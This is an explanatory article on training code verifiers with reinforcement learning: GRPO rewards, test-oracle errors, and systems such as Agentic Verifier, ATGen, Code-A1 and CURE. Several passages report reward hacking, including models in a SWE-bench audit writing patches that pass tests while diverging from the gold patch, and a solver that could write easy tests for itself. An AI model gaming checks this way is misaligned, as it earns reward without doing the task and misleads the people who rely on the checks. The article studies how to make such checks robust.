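# Training verifiers with reinforcement learning when correct reference programs are scarce

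## What is a verifier, and why does training one need correct programs?

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a candidate answer is correct. The model that produces the candidate answers is called the solver. For software, the simplest verifier is a set of tests. It runs the solver's program on some inputs, compares the outputs with the right ones and accepts the program if they all match. A language model can also act as a verifier by reading the program and judging it without running it. Developers train models to do this partly because building an environment that can run arbitrary code takes a lot of work, and partly because some tasks have no natural pass-or-fail test.

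Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a reward for the good ones, has become a standard way to train solvers, and researchers now use it on verifiers too. The reward depends on an oracle, which is whatever decides during training whether an answer counts as correct. For code, the oracle usually depends on a reference program (or ground-truth program), a program that people accept as correct for the task and run to obtain the expected outputs. Reference programs are scarce, and training a verifier requires them just as training a solver does.

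Suppose the task is to print the largest sum of any non-empty contiguous run in a list of integers. For [2, −5, 4, 1], the answer is 5, from the run 4, 1. A common mistake is to start the "best sum so far" at zero. The resulting program is correct unless every number is negative. For [−3, −1], it prints 0 instead of −1.

### Attempt, check, update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model (the solver) writes several attempts at a task. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An optimiser then adjusts the solver's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more probable, and the process repeats with another task. Once the tasks and checks exist, nobody has to grade the attempts by hand.

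The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Until then, developers had mostly rewarded language models using a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function. Half of its roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known final answers, and half were instructions whose constraints a short function could check. It left code for later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular and added about 17,000 programming competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes, with rewards based on running tests. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the check without doing the intended task. It also excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness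 is hard to determine. These decisions limited the method to tasks with a trusted answer or trusted tests.

DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. The score is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

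Suppose the solver writes four programs for the largest-sum task and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The first program's advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. The optimiser then makes the first program more probable and the other three less probable.

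If all four programs receive the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task, whether the programs were all right or all wrong. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a task is the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the right and the wrong attempts. The update is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the attempts are all right or all wrong. Using a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling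 until the batch contains only mixed ones.

GRPO compares the rewards that an oracle gives to different attempts at the same problem, and makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not the rewards are correct. An oracle that gives every attempt the same reward is therefore useless for training, even if most of those rewards are right.

### Where the expected output comes from

A test consists of an input and an expected output. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) defines the standard reward for code as 1 if the program's output equals the expected output on every test in the suite, and 0 otherwise.

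A language model can easily write test inputs, or write a small program that generates thousands of them. The expected outputs are harder to get because somebody has to know the correct answers. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test-writing system in which the model supplies only the input, so that it cannot invent a wrong output. The system runs a verified standard solution on the input and records what it prints. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did much the same on a larger scale. It used GPT-4o to write input generators, collected up to eight human-written correct programs per problem, and kept the outputs if two of those programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The model calls cost about 23 cents a problem. *HARDTESTGEN* dropped the problems for which it could find no correct program.

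The reference program turns a list of numbers into a test by supplying the correct output. For [−3, −1] a correct program prints −1, and the pair "[−3, −1], −1" catches the zero mistake. The list is a distinguishing input, meaning a valid input on which two programs give different outputs. Finding one can be hard. Shi and colleagues remark that constructing an input that breaks a given contest program is often no easier than solving the problem.

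### Wrong verdicts in both directions

A false positive is a wrong answer that the oracle accepts. If the test suite for the largest-sum task contains no list with only negative numbers, the faulty program passes every test and receives full reward. This can happen even if the reference program is perfect, because it was never run on such a list. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies this as the basic weakness of tests, since any suite covers only a fraction of possible inputs.

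A false negative is a right answer that the oracle rejects. Suppose someone mistakes the faulty program for a correct one and uses it to compute the expected outputs. The suite then contains the test "[−3, −1], 0", which a correct program fails.

The effect on training follows from the GRPO formula. Suppose the solver writes one correct program, one with the zero mistake, and two that crash. The table gives each program's reward and advantage under three oracles.

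| Attempt | Correct outputs, all-negative list included | Correct outputs, no all-negative list | Outputs from the faulty program, all-negative list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Prints 0 on all-negative lists | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Crashes (two programs) | 0 (−0.58 each) | 0 (−1.00 each) | 0 (−0.58 each) |

When the tests miss a bug, the optimiser reinforces the faulty program as strongly as the correct one. Training against a bad reference program reinforces its mistake and discourages the right answer. Researchers often combine both kinds of error in a single number, J, the rate at which an oracle accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

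Real oracles often make both kinds of error. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested for false positives on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from real software projects. Each task comes with a reference fix, called the "gold patch". An attacking model tried to write a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so a test suite that looks adequate against one solver may not be adequate against a better one. These rates may overstate the number of false positives, because a patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be acceptable.

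False negatives have more ordinary causes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took 122 problems from CodeContests, a widely used collection of programming-contest tasks, and ran each problem's tests on the solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed. In some cases, the task allowed several correct outputs but the tests accepted only one. The largest-sum task would have this problem if it asked for the run instead of its sum, because three different runs in [3, −3, 3] add up to 3. In other cases, an automatically altered input broke the task's rules, as an empty list would in the largest-sum task.

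Repair tasks in real codebases appear to be worse. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of software repairs, and found that the tests in 1,091 of them, nearly half, reject legitimate fixes. The auditing models had to demonstrate each case by writing a patch that followed the task statement, differed from the gold patch in some detail the statement left open, and failed the tests. Deciding whether a patch follows the statement still takes judgement, but models from two companies agreed on 963 of the cases.

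The more common error depends on the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one set of mathematics problems a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

A small experiment provides direct evidence that better tests make for better training. He and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 5,000 problems, one with tests from an existing dataset, TACO, and the other with their own tests. When both suites were used to check one small model's programs for the harder problems, only 18% of the programs that TACO's tests accepted were correct, compared with 56% for the new tests. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.5% of 105 evaluation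 problems on a single try. It solved 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the new ones, a difference of two or three problems that could easily be noise. With ten tries per problem, the gap was wider, at 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with the new ones.

### The verifier needs an oracle too

A verifier, a model trained to judge programs, could supply the rewards in place of such leaky tests, but training it usually still requires correct programs. The verifier also learns from rewards, which depend on whether its verdicts are right. Suppose it reads the faulty largest-sum program and answers "correct". The reward can be withheld only if the training data already labels that program "wrong", and such labels usually come from running tests whose expected outputs were produced by a correct reference program.

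DeepSeek had test cases for every coding prompt when it trained *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), but considered some of the suites too thin to use directly as a reward. It instead trained a reward model on the pass-or-fail results and used that model's scores, which worked clearly better on its in-house programming problems. A reward model can evidently compensate for some of the noise in its labels. But the labels still came from the thin tests, so any incorrect program that passed its tests would have been labeled a success.

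In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. They sampled programs from a range of models, tested them all, and assembled lists of two to five programs in which exactly one had passed every test. The verifier read each list without running the programs and received a reward of 1 for picking the one that had passed. The best 14-billion-parameter version picked correctly 88% of the time on new problems of the same kind, compared with about 32% for random guessing. The 88% measures agreement with the tests. If a faulty program passed them, the verifier was rewarded for choosing it in training, and the evaluation counted that choice as correct.

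The tests therefore had to be good, and the researchers checked them against programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of the correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones. The contests' official judging systems had labeled those submissions by running tests that the problem setters prepared, so the labels ultimately depended on a person who had solved the problem.

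### Why references run short

Competition programming has the best supply of correct programs in the field, but even that supply is limited. He and colleagues gathered problems from 13 contest sites and found correct programs for 68% of them. Most of the official tests are proprietary. Submitting each attempt to the contest site would give a reliable verdict, but this is far too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs many verdicts per problem. DeepSeek faced the same obstacle with 7,655 problems from two contest sites. It had a model write test generators, then filtered the generated tests using known correct and incorrect submissions.

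Each further requirement for reliability shrinks the pool of problems. *CodeContests+* (2025), a rebuilt version of CodeContests, found at least ten correct and ten incorrect submissions for 10,166 problems, enough to measure how well the tests work. The filters in *Aletheia* on error rates, number of tests and running time left 4,903. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) removed problems with several valid outputs, required tests that cover edge cases, dropped problems that a strong model failed in all eight attempts, and kept 8,520. These filters also change the mix of problems, keeping those with one fixed output and thorough tests and removing open-ended or very difficult ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, also discards coding problems without tests, since they can provide no reward.

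Outside competitions, there are often no reference programs to filter. For example, a request for a new feature in an existing application has no reference program because nobody has written the feature yet. If a correct version existed, there would be less reason to ask a model for one. Reference programs are also missing when a model continues to train on its users' problems. These problems come with neither test inputs nor trusted outputs, so the standard reward cannot be computed.

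## How is a verifier trained when correct programs are available?

Researchers have used correct programs from programming contests to train two types of verifier. One type writes an input, or a complete test, on which a faulty program will fail when it is run. The other type, as in *Aletheia*, only reads code. These systems need the correct programs at different points in training.

### Finding an input that separates two programs

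Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a verifier called Agentic Verifier to find distinguishing inputs. It is meant to help choose among many programs that a solver has written for the same problem when nobody knows the expected outputs. The usual method is a vote in which all the programs run on the same inputs, each program gets a point whenever it prints the most common output for an input, and the program with the most points wins.

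A vote is informative only if correct and incorrect programs print different outputs, and on random inputs they often print the same one. Suppose the lists in the largest-sum task have 20 numbers, each as likely to be negative as not. An all-negative list then turns up about once in a million tries, so a program with the zero mistake will almost always score as well as a correct one. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on USACO, a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, where voting on 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs worked much better than voting on 64 random ones.

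In each training task, the verifier receives a problem and two candidate programs. It can run code over several turns, for example to try both programs on an input and compare what they print. It finishes by writing an input generator, a small program that prints one test input. The training system runs the generator, checks the input against the problem's rules and gives it to both programs. The reward is:

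- −1 if the input breaks the rules or the generator is empty
- 0 if the input is valid but both programs print the same output
- 1 if the input is valid and the outputs differ

Suppose one candidate is a correct largest-sum program and the other mistakenly starts its best sum at zero. The verifier earns −1 for an empty list, because the task requires a non-empty run. It earns 0 for [2, −5, 4, 1], because both programs print 5, and 1 for [−3, −1], because the outputs differ. A verifier that reads the code can find such a list directly by noticing the starting value and looking for a list in which every run has a negative sum.

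Three reward levels help on difficult pairs. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and −1, the GRPO formula gives each valid input an advantage of +0.58 and the invalid one −1.73. The verifier therefore learns to follow the input rules even from a pair it cannot yet separate. If one of the valid attempts succeeds, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and −1 and the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the optimiser reinforces only the distinguishing input.

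### Where the correct programs come in

This reward depends only on whether two programs differ, so it would be the same if both were wrong. The system computes it without running a reference program. The researchers use the reference programs earlier, when they build the tasks.

Ma and colleagues collected problems from public datasets with reliable tests and from contest sites, along with submissions labeled correct or incorrect and a few human-written reference programs. Where a problem had no tests, they had a language model propose inputs and ran several reference programs on them. They kept an input only if a large majority of the programs agreed on the output, because disagreement often means that the problem allows several right answers or that one of the references is mislabeled. From the remaining inputs, they chose those that caught the largest number of incorrect programs, ending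 up with about 60 tests per problem.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter model, wrote candidate programs. Each training task pairs two of these programs that gave different outputs on at least one test, so every task can be solved. Without this guarantee, a reward of 0 could mean either that the verifier missed a difference or that there was none to find.

The rules for valid inputs also need checking. A language model wrote an input validator for each problem, and the researchers kept only validators that were consistent with all the high-confidence tests. This removes validators that are too strict. A validator that is too lenient can still pass, because the tests contain only inputs that the reference programs handled consistently. For example, if a validator wrongly accepted an empty list, the verifier could earn a reward of 1 for that input when two correct programs handle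 it differently.

In the first stage, a 235-billion-parameter model attempted the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 of the larger model's successful sessions. In the second, they ran 400 steps of GRPO on 10,000 tasks, favoring pairs with a low success rate in the first stage and pairs that few inputs can separate. On 500 held-out tasks, the share of distinguishing inputs rose during reinforcement learning and the share of invalid inputs fell.

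### Results against random inputs and model-written tests

The table gives the percentage of problems solved after choosing one program out of 64. The first number in each cell is for programs by the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver, and the second is for the 235-billion-parameter one. For "Model-written tests", a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs, and the column shows the better of two such methods, CodeT and CodeRM.

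| Benchmark | Program picked at random | Model-written tests | Random inputs | Agentic Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 / 75.4 | 69.8 / 80.4 | 70.2 / 82.2 | 74.5 / 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 / 74.7 | 71.4 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 78.9 | 73.7 / 82.9 |
| OJBench | 28.9 / 37.1 | 32.1 / 40.6 | 34.1 / 44.2 | 34.9 / 48.6 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 / 23.6 | 21.3 / 27.4 | 22.2 / 29.7 | 25.8 / 31.2 |
| Codeforces | 33.2 / 39.7 | 42.3 / 46.9 | 40.1 / 45.4 | 46.4 / 50.9 |

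The trained verifier comes first in all ten comparisons, beating random inputs by 0.8 to 6.3 points. Some of these gaps amount to only a few problems. The 0.8 points on OJBench is two problems out of 232, and the 6.3 points on Codeforces is four out of 64. Ma and colleagues also built the Codeforces tests with the same procedure as their training data, which may favor their verifier there. The consistency across benchmarks is more convincing than any single gap. Each method used 512 inputs or tests per problem, but the verifier needs more compute because it goes through a whole session of reasoning and running code for each input, whereas a random generator can print hundreds.

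Training mattered more than model size. With 64 inputs per problem and programs from the larger solver, the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 82.4% on LiveCodeBench and 47.3% on OJBench, compared with 79.5% and 43.2% when the untrained 235-billion-parameter model wrote the inputs.

Ma and colleagues report that the advantage is largest on the hard problems in OJBench, where the verifier raised the larger solver's score to 44.0%, compared with 24.7% for random inputs. This breakdown by difficulty is hard to interpret because no weighted average of the reported easy, medium and hard scores equals the overall OJBench scores in the table. The two sets of figures must come from different problems or different runs.

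The verifier also found mistakes in a benchmark. In one problem, the goal is to get the largest total score by repeatedly removing two neighboring numbers from a list and scoring their difference. Two programs had passed every benchmark test, but on a seven-number list from the verifier, one printed the correct answer, 159, and the other printed 167 because it had paired numbers that can never become neighbors.

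### Predicting the output as well

A distinguishing input shows that at least one of two programs is wrong, but not which. A complete test, with an expected output, can judge a program on its own. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a verifier to write such tests. It reads a problem and one faulty program, then writes an input and predicts the right output. The reward has three equally weighted parts:

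- accuracy, if the reference program prints the predicted output on that input
- attack, if the prediction is accurate and the faulty program crashes or prints something else
- format, if the response has the required layout

For the program with the zero mistake, the test "[−3, −1], −1" earns all three parts of the reward. The test "[2, −5, 4, 1], 5" is accurate but earns no attack reward, because it doesn't expose the mistake. The test "[−3, −1], 0" has an input that exposes the mistake, but the reference program prints −1 for it, so the verifier gets only the format reward. The reference program therefore has to run on every input the verifier writes, throughout training.

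ATGen also uses a trusted test suite, but to find harder faulty programs for training. As the verifier improves, the faulty programs in the training set become too easy for it. The system then samples new programs from another model, GPT-4o-mini, and looks for one that passes the verifier's latest test but fails the human-written suite. Failing the suite confirms that the program is wrong. Without this check, the program might be correct, and the verifier would be looking for a bug that does not exist.

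The best 7-billion-parameter version predicted the right output for 74.4% of its tests, and 37.0% of its tests both had the right output and exposed the bug. Before training, the same model scored 26.6% and 14.4%. GPT-4-turbo, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 41.2% and 23.4%. Without the newly sampled faulty programs, the results were 71.6% and 34.0%, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the reference program.

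The verifier was limited mainly by its ability to predict outputs. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave it one reward for any input that would expose the bug if paired with the right output, and a separate reward for predicting outputs correctly. The share of inputs that could expose the bug rose to 62.6%, from about 47% under the ordinary reward. But the share of correct predictions fell from 65.6% to 44.7%, and the share of tests with both a bug-exposing input and a correct output stayed at about 30%. Inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual cases, and their outputs are harder to work out. Agentic Verifier avoids this difficulty by not requiring the verifier to predict outputs.

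### Training the solver and the test writer together

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver and a test-writing verifier against each other. The solver gets a higher reward when its programs pass the tests, and the test writer gets a higher reward when the programs fail. The two are separate models because a single model could increase its solver reward by writing easy tests for its own programs. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the program from the test writer. Code-A1 lets the test writer read the program, which makes the tests more useful. When the researchers hid the program, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on three coding benchmarks fell from 56.95% to 55.00%.

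The test writer produces five tests at a time, each with a predicted output. The system runs every input on the reference program and discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If only the predicted output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference program's output and keeps the test. The test writer's reward is:

reward = α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

Validity is the fraction of its tests that run, are unique and have the right predicted output. Difficulty is initially the fraction of tests that the solver's program fails. Later, the system keeps a list of tests the solver has failed, and difficulty depends on whether new tests are harder than those.

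Suppose the test writer writes five tests for the program with the zero mistake. Two of the tests are all-negative lists, and the test writer gets the output wrong for one of them. The system corrects that output, and the program then fails both lists. Four of the five original outputs were right, so validity is 0.8, and the program fails two of the five tests, so difficulty is 0.4. With α at 0.5, the value the researchers chose, the reward is 0.6. Another set contains five simple lists such as [5], all with the right output, and the program passes them all. Its validity is 1 and its difficulty is 0, so the reward is 0.5. If α were 1, the simple set would earn the higher reward, 1 compared with 0.8.

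Training results confirmed this. With α at 1, the test writer ended up writing trivial tests, and the solver received high rewards without learning much. Training became unstable with α at 0 because the test writer was not rewarded for predicting outputs correctly.

Solvers trained in this way did slightly better than solvers trained on human-written tests, by 0.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.0 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 7 billion. In one example, the task was to list all the unique triplets in a list that add up to a target. The solver's program sometimes listed the same triplet twice, but it passed all the human-written tests. By the end of training, the test writer was producing lists like [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the mistake. These results suggest that a reference program can make human-written tests unnecessary. The method still needs the reference program, and the researchers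 list this as a limitation.

### Why a test should do more than pass correct code

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a system that trains without reference programs but needs gold unit tests, which are trusted tests that come with each problem. For each problem, a single model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests, basing the tests only on the problem statement. CURE runs every program on the gold tests and counts it as correct only if it passes them all.

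CURE calculates the reward for a new test by running both correct and wrong programs on it. If all the correct programs pass the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The table compares the two rewards on four tests for the largest-sum task. The solver wrote one correct program, one with the zero mistake and two that crash. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

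| Generated test | Correct program | Wrong programs that pass | Reward for passing correct code | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1], −1 | Passes | 0 of 3 | 1 (+1.00) | 3 (+1.26) |
| [5], 5 | Passes | 1 of 3 | 1 (+1.00) | 2 (+0.63) |
| [1, 2], 4 | Fails | 0 of 3 | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.63) |
| [−3, −1], 0 | Fails | 1 of 3 | 0 (−1.00) | −1 (−1.26) |

The simple reward treats the first two tests as equally good, although only the first catches the zero mistake. Over many attempts, the second test gets a higher average reward because its output is so easy to predict that the model almost never gets it wrong. The optimiser therefore pushes the model toward trivial tests. With CURE's reward, the harder test gets the higher average reward, even though the model is more likely to get its output wrong.

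The formula comes from an analysis of how well a set of generated tests can rank programs. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The analysis assumes that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. The quantity that matters is:

μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b

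This is J with a single generated test as the oracle. If μ is above zero, adding tests brings the chance of ranking a correct program above a wrong one ever closer to 1, and a larger μ means fewer tests are needed. The simple reward only increases p. After a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of wrong tests. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%.

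Across five benchmarks and two model sizes, CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 points. It also raised the share of problems solved by 9.0 points when the generated tests were used to choose among 16 programs. On Codeforces problems, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, although the model could solve only 12.1% of those problems in one attempt. A model can evidently write correct tests for problems it cannot solve. It can work out the answer for a small input step by step even if it cannot find an algorithm fast enough for large ones.

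Gold tests can miss mistakes. If they contain no all-negative list, the program with the zero mistake passes them and counts as correct. The reward for the test "[−3, −1], −1" then drops from 3 to 0 because the test fails that program, while the trivial test "[5], 5" still earns 2. In this case CURE discourages the test that would reveal the gap in the gold tests. ATGen and Code-A1 avoid this problem because a reference program can supply the right output for a new input.

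### Judging code without running it

A verifier that only reads code needs correct programs just once, when researchers label its training data. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used this simpler setting to test which parts of reinforcement learning are worthwhile. Their full method has three components. The verifier writes a long thinking trace of up to about 16,000 tokens before it answers. It learns from its wrong verdicts (negative samples) as well as its right ones. Training is on-policy, meaning that the verifier learns from answers it has just produced rather than from a stored collection.

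The researchers removed one component at a time. The table shows how often the verifier picked the correct program, averaged over four test sets. Random guessing scores 32.1%.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| No long thinking traces | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| No negative samples | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
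| No on-policy training | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |

Thinking traces matter more for larger verifiers. Removing them lowers the score by 9 points at the smallest size and 26 at the largest. However, the verifiers without long traces also started from a different model and were limited to about 4,000 tokens. With the same limit, the 14-billion-parameter verifier that used thinking traces scored 62.7%, so the style of reasoning accounts for about 8 points of the difference and the higher token limit accounts for the rest.

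On-policy training shows the opposite pattern. Removing it lowers the score by 23 points at the smallest size and by fewer than 7 at the largest. Without on-policy training, the smallest verifier scored below chance, largely because it gave a readable answer only 43% of the time. For the largest verifier, the stored collection may be better value. Training on it cost about $7 a step, including creating the collection, compared with $37 for the full method.

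Negative samples add 12 to 13 points at every verifier size and keep training stable. Without them, the larger verifiers' rewards sometimes fell during training. The researchers had to limit training to five correct answers per task, because using all of them led to overfitting on easy tasks and left the 14-billion-parameter verifier at 51.2%.

The four test sets measure how well the full method performs when the data differs from its training data. The training programs came from solvers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests.

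| Test set | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs from solvers of 27 to 70 billion parameters | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Misleading comments added to the programs | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier lost only about 4 points when the programs came from stronger solvers, or when comments misstated whether a program was correct. It lost 21 points when the wrong programs were nearly right. On these harder lists, on-policy training made no clear difference at 14 billion parameters (66.8% with it and 67.6% without), while the verifier without long thinking traces scored only 44.2%.

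Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested their verifiers on a more practical task, choosing one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing by running the tests solved 26.2%. The 21 verifiers ranged from 16.6% to 24.8%, so the best one achieved about 87% of the improvement from running the tests, without running any code. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs with different random seeds, and some of the differences between verifiers are small enough to be due to chance.

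### What each system needs from a reference

| System | What the verifier produces | What it needs from a reference | When it needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Verifier | An input that separates two programs | Reliable tests, or several reference programs from which to build them | While building the program pairs and checking the input validators |
| ATGen | An input and its expected output | A reference program and a trusted test suite | The program for every reward, the suite whenever the system looks for a new faulty program |
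| Code-A1 | Five tests aimed at one program | A reference program | For every generated test, to check or correct its output |
| CURE | Tests based on the problem statement | Gold unit tests | For every program the solver writes, to decide whether it counts as correct |
| Aletheia | A choice among two to five programs | Tests checked against submissions already labeled correct or incorrect | While labeling the training lists |

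## What can stand in for a correct program?

Software testers faced a shortage of correct programs long before anyone trained language models on code. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer that nobody knows yet, so testers have nothing to compare the output with. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications on this difficulty, which testers call the test oracle problem. Tools for generating test inputs had improved for decades, but in most industrial testing a person still had to decide whether each output was right.

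Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behavior (no false positives) and complete if it accepts all correct behavior (no false negatives). In general, an oracle cannot be both. The simplest oracles detect only obvious failures such as crashes. For the largest-sum task, a crash detector is complete because a correct program never crashes on a valid list, but it also accepts the program that starts its best sum at zero. A formal specification, which states mathematically what the program must do, could be used to check every output, but most software has none.

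Several substitutes for a reference program fall between these extremes. They differ in what they can confirm and in whether they tend to accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

### A slow program that tries everything

A contest solution has to be both correct and fast, but a correct program is often easy to write if it can be slow. For the largest-sum task, a slow program can list every run, add up each one and print the largest total. For [−3, −1], the totals are −3, −1 and −4, so it prints −1, which exposes the zero mistake.

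Short inputs can also expose bugs that long random inputs rarely trigger. All-negative lists almost never turn up among random lists of 20 numbers, but they make up 14 of the 155 possible lists of one to three whole numbers from −2 to 2. A tester can run all 155 and catch the mistake 14 times.

He and colleagues tried this approach for problems that have no reference program. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a brute-force program, an input validator, and ten generators that each produce one small, tricky input. The brute-force program supplies the expected outputs. An eleventh test uses an input of the maximum size, and a program passes it if it finishes in time, regardless of its output.

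In one problem, a player lays out two rows of cards, including wildcards that can each become any of seven letters. The program must decide whether the rows can match. Claude could not solve this problem directly. Its brute-force program tried every replacement, which is impractical beyond about ten cards, but its outputs on small inputs were all correct.

He et al. compared their tests with those from AceCoder, a method in which one model writes inputs and expected outputs directly and a second model's solution filters out suspicious tests. They used 165 problems from the contest site AtCoder, with 50 programs for each.

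| Tests written without a reference program | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 32.5% | 2.6% | 0.65 |
| Brute-force program | 17.7% | 2.2% | 0.80 |

These error rates matter more when the solver is less accurate. If half of its programs are right, about 85% of the programs that pass the brute-force tests will be right. If only a tenth are right, the figure drops to 38%, because far more of the programs being tested are wrong.

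He and colleagues used tests based on human-written reference programs to check programs from three models on 1,253 problems. Averaged over difficulty levels, 79% to 93% of the accepted programs were correct, depending on the model, and the tests accepted 92% to 96% of the correct programs. These results do not show how much accuracy the tests lose without a reference, because the problems and solvers were different. He and colleagues used the reference-based tests as a GRPO reward, but they only measured the quality of the brute-force tests.

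Tests built from a slow, exhaustive program mostly err by accepting incorrect programs. Suppose a program that finds the largest sum of a non-empty run of numbers stores its total in a type that cannot hold values above about two billion. It gives the right answer on every small test and passes the large test, which only checks that it finishes in time. False negatives occur when whoever writes the slow program misreads the task. If they overlook the word "non-empty" and allow the empty run, whose sum is 0, the slow program prints 0 for [−3, −1] instead of −1. The tests then reject correct programs and accept those that make the same mistake.

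### Agreement among separately written programs

Another option is to have several people write the program independently and compare the outputs. Barr and colleagues call a second version a pseudo-oracle. With three or more versions, the majority output can serve as the expected one. Engineers of safety-critical systems call this N-version programming. According to the software-engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026), the idea dates from 1978 but did not spread widely because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again.

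The benefit depends on whether the programs make their mistakes on different inputs. Suppose five programs are each wrong on 30% of inputs, and wrong programs always print the same wrong output. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five programs are wrong. The majority is wrong about 16% of the time, roughly half as often as a single program. With 25 programs, this falls to about 2%. But if all the programs fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong 30% of the time no matter how many programs vote. If they all fail on the same 15% of inputs and their remaining errors are independent, adding programs cannot bring the error rate below 15%.

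Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simulated missile-defense system. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a "gold" reference program that had already been through several million.

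Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, ten times the roughly 126 that would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

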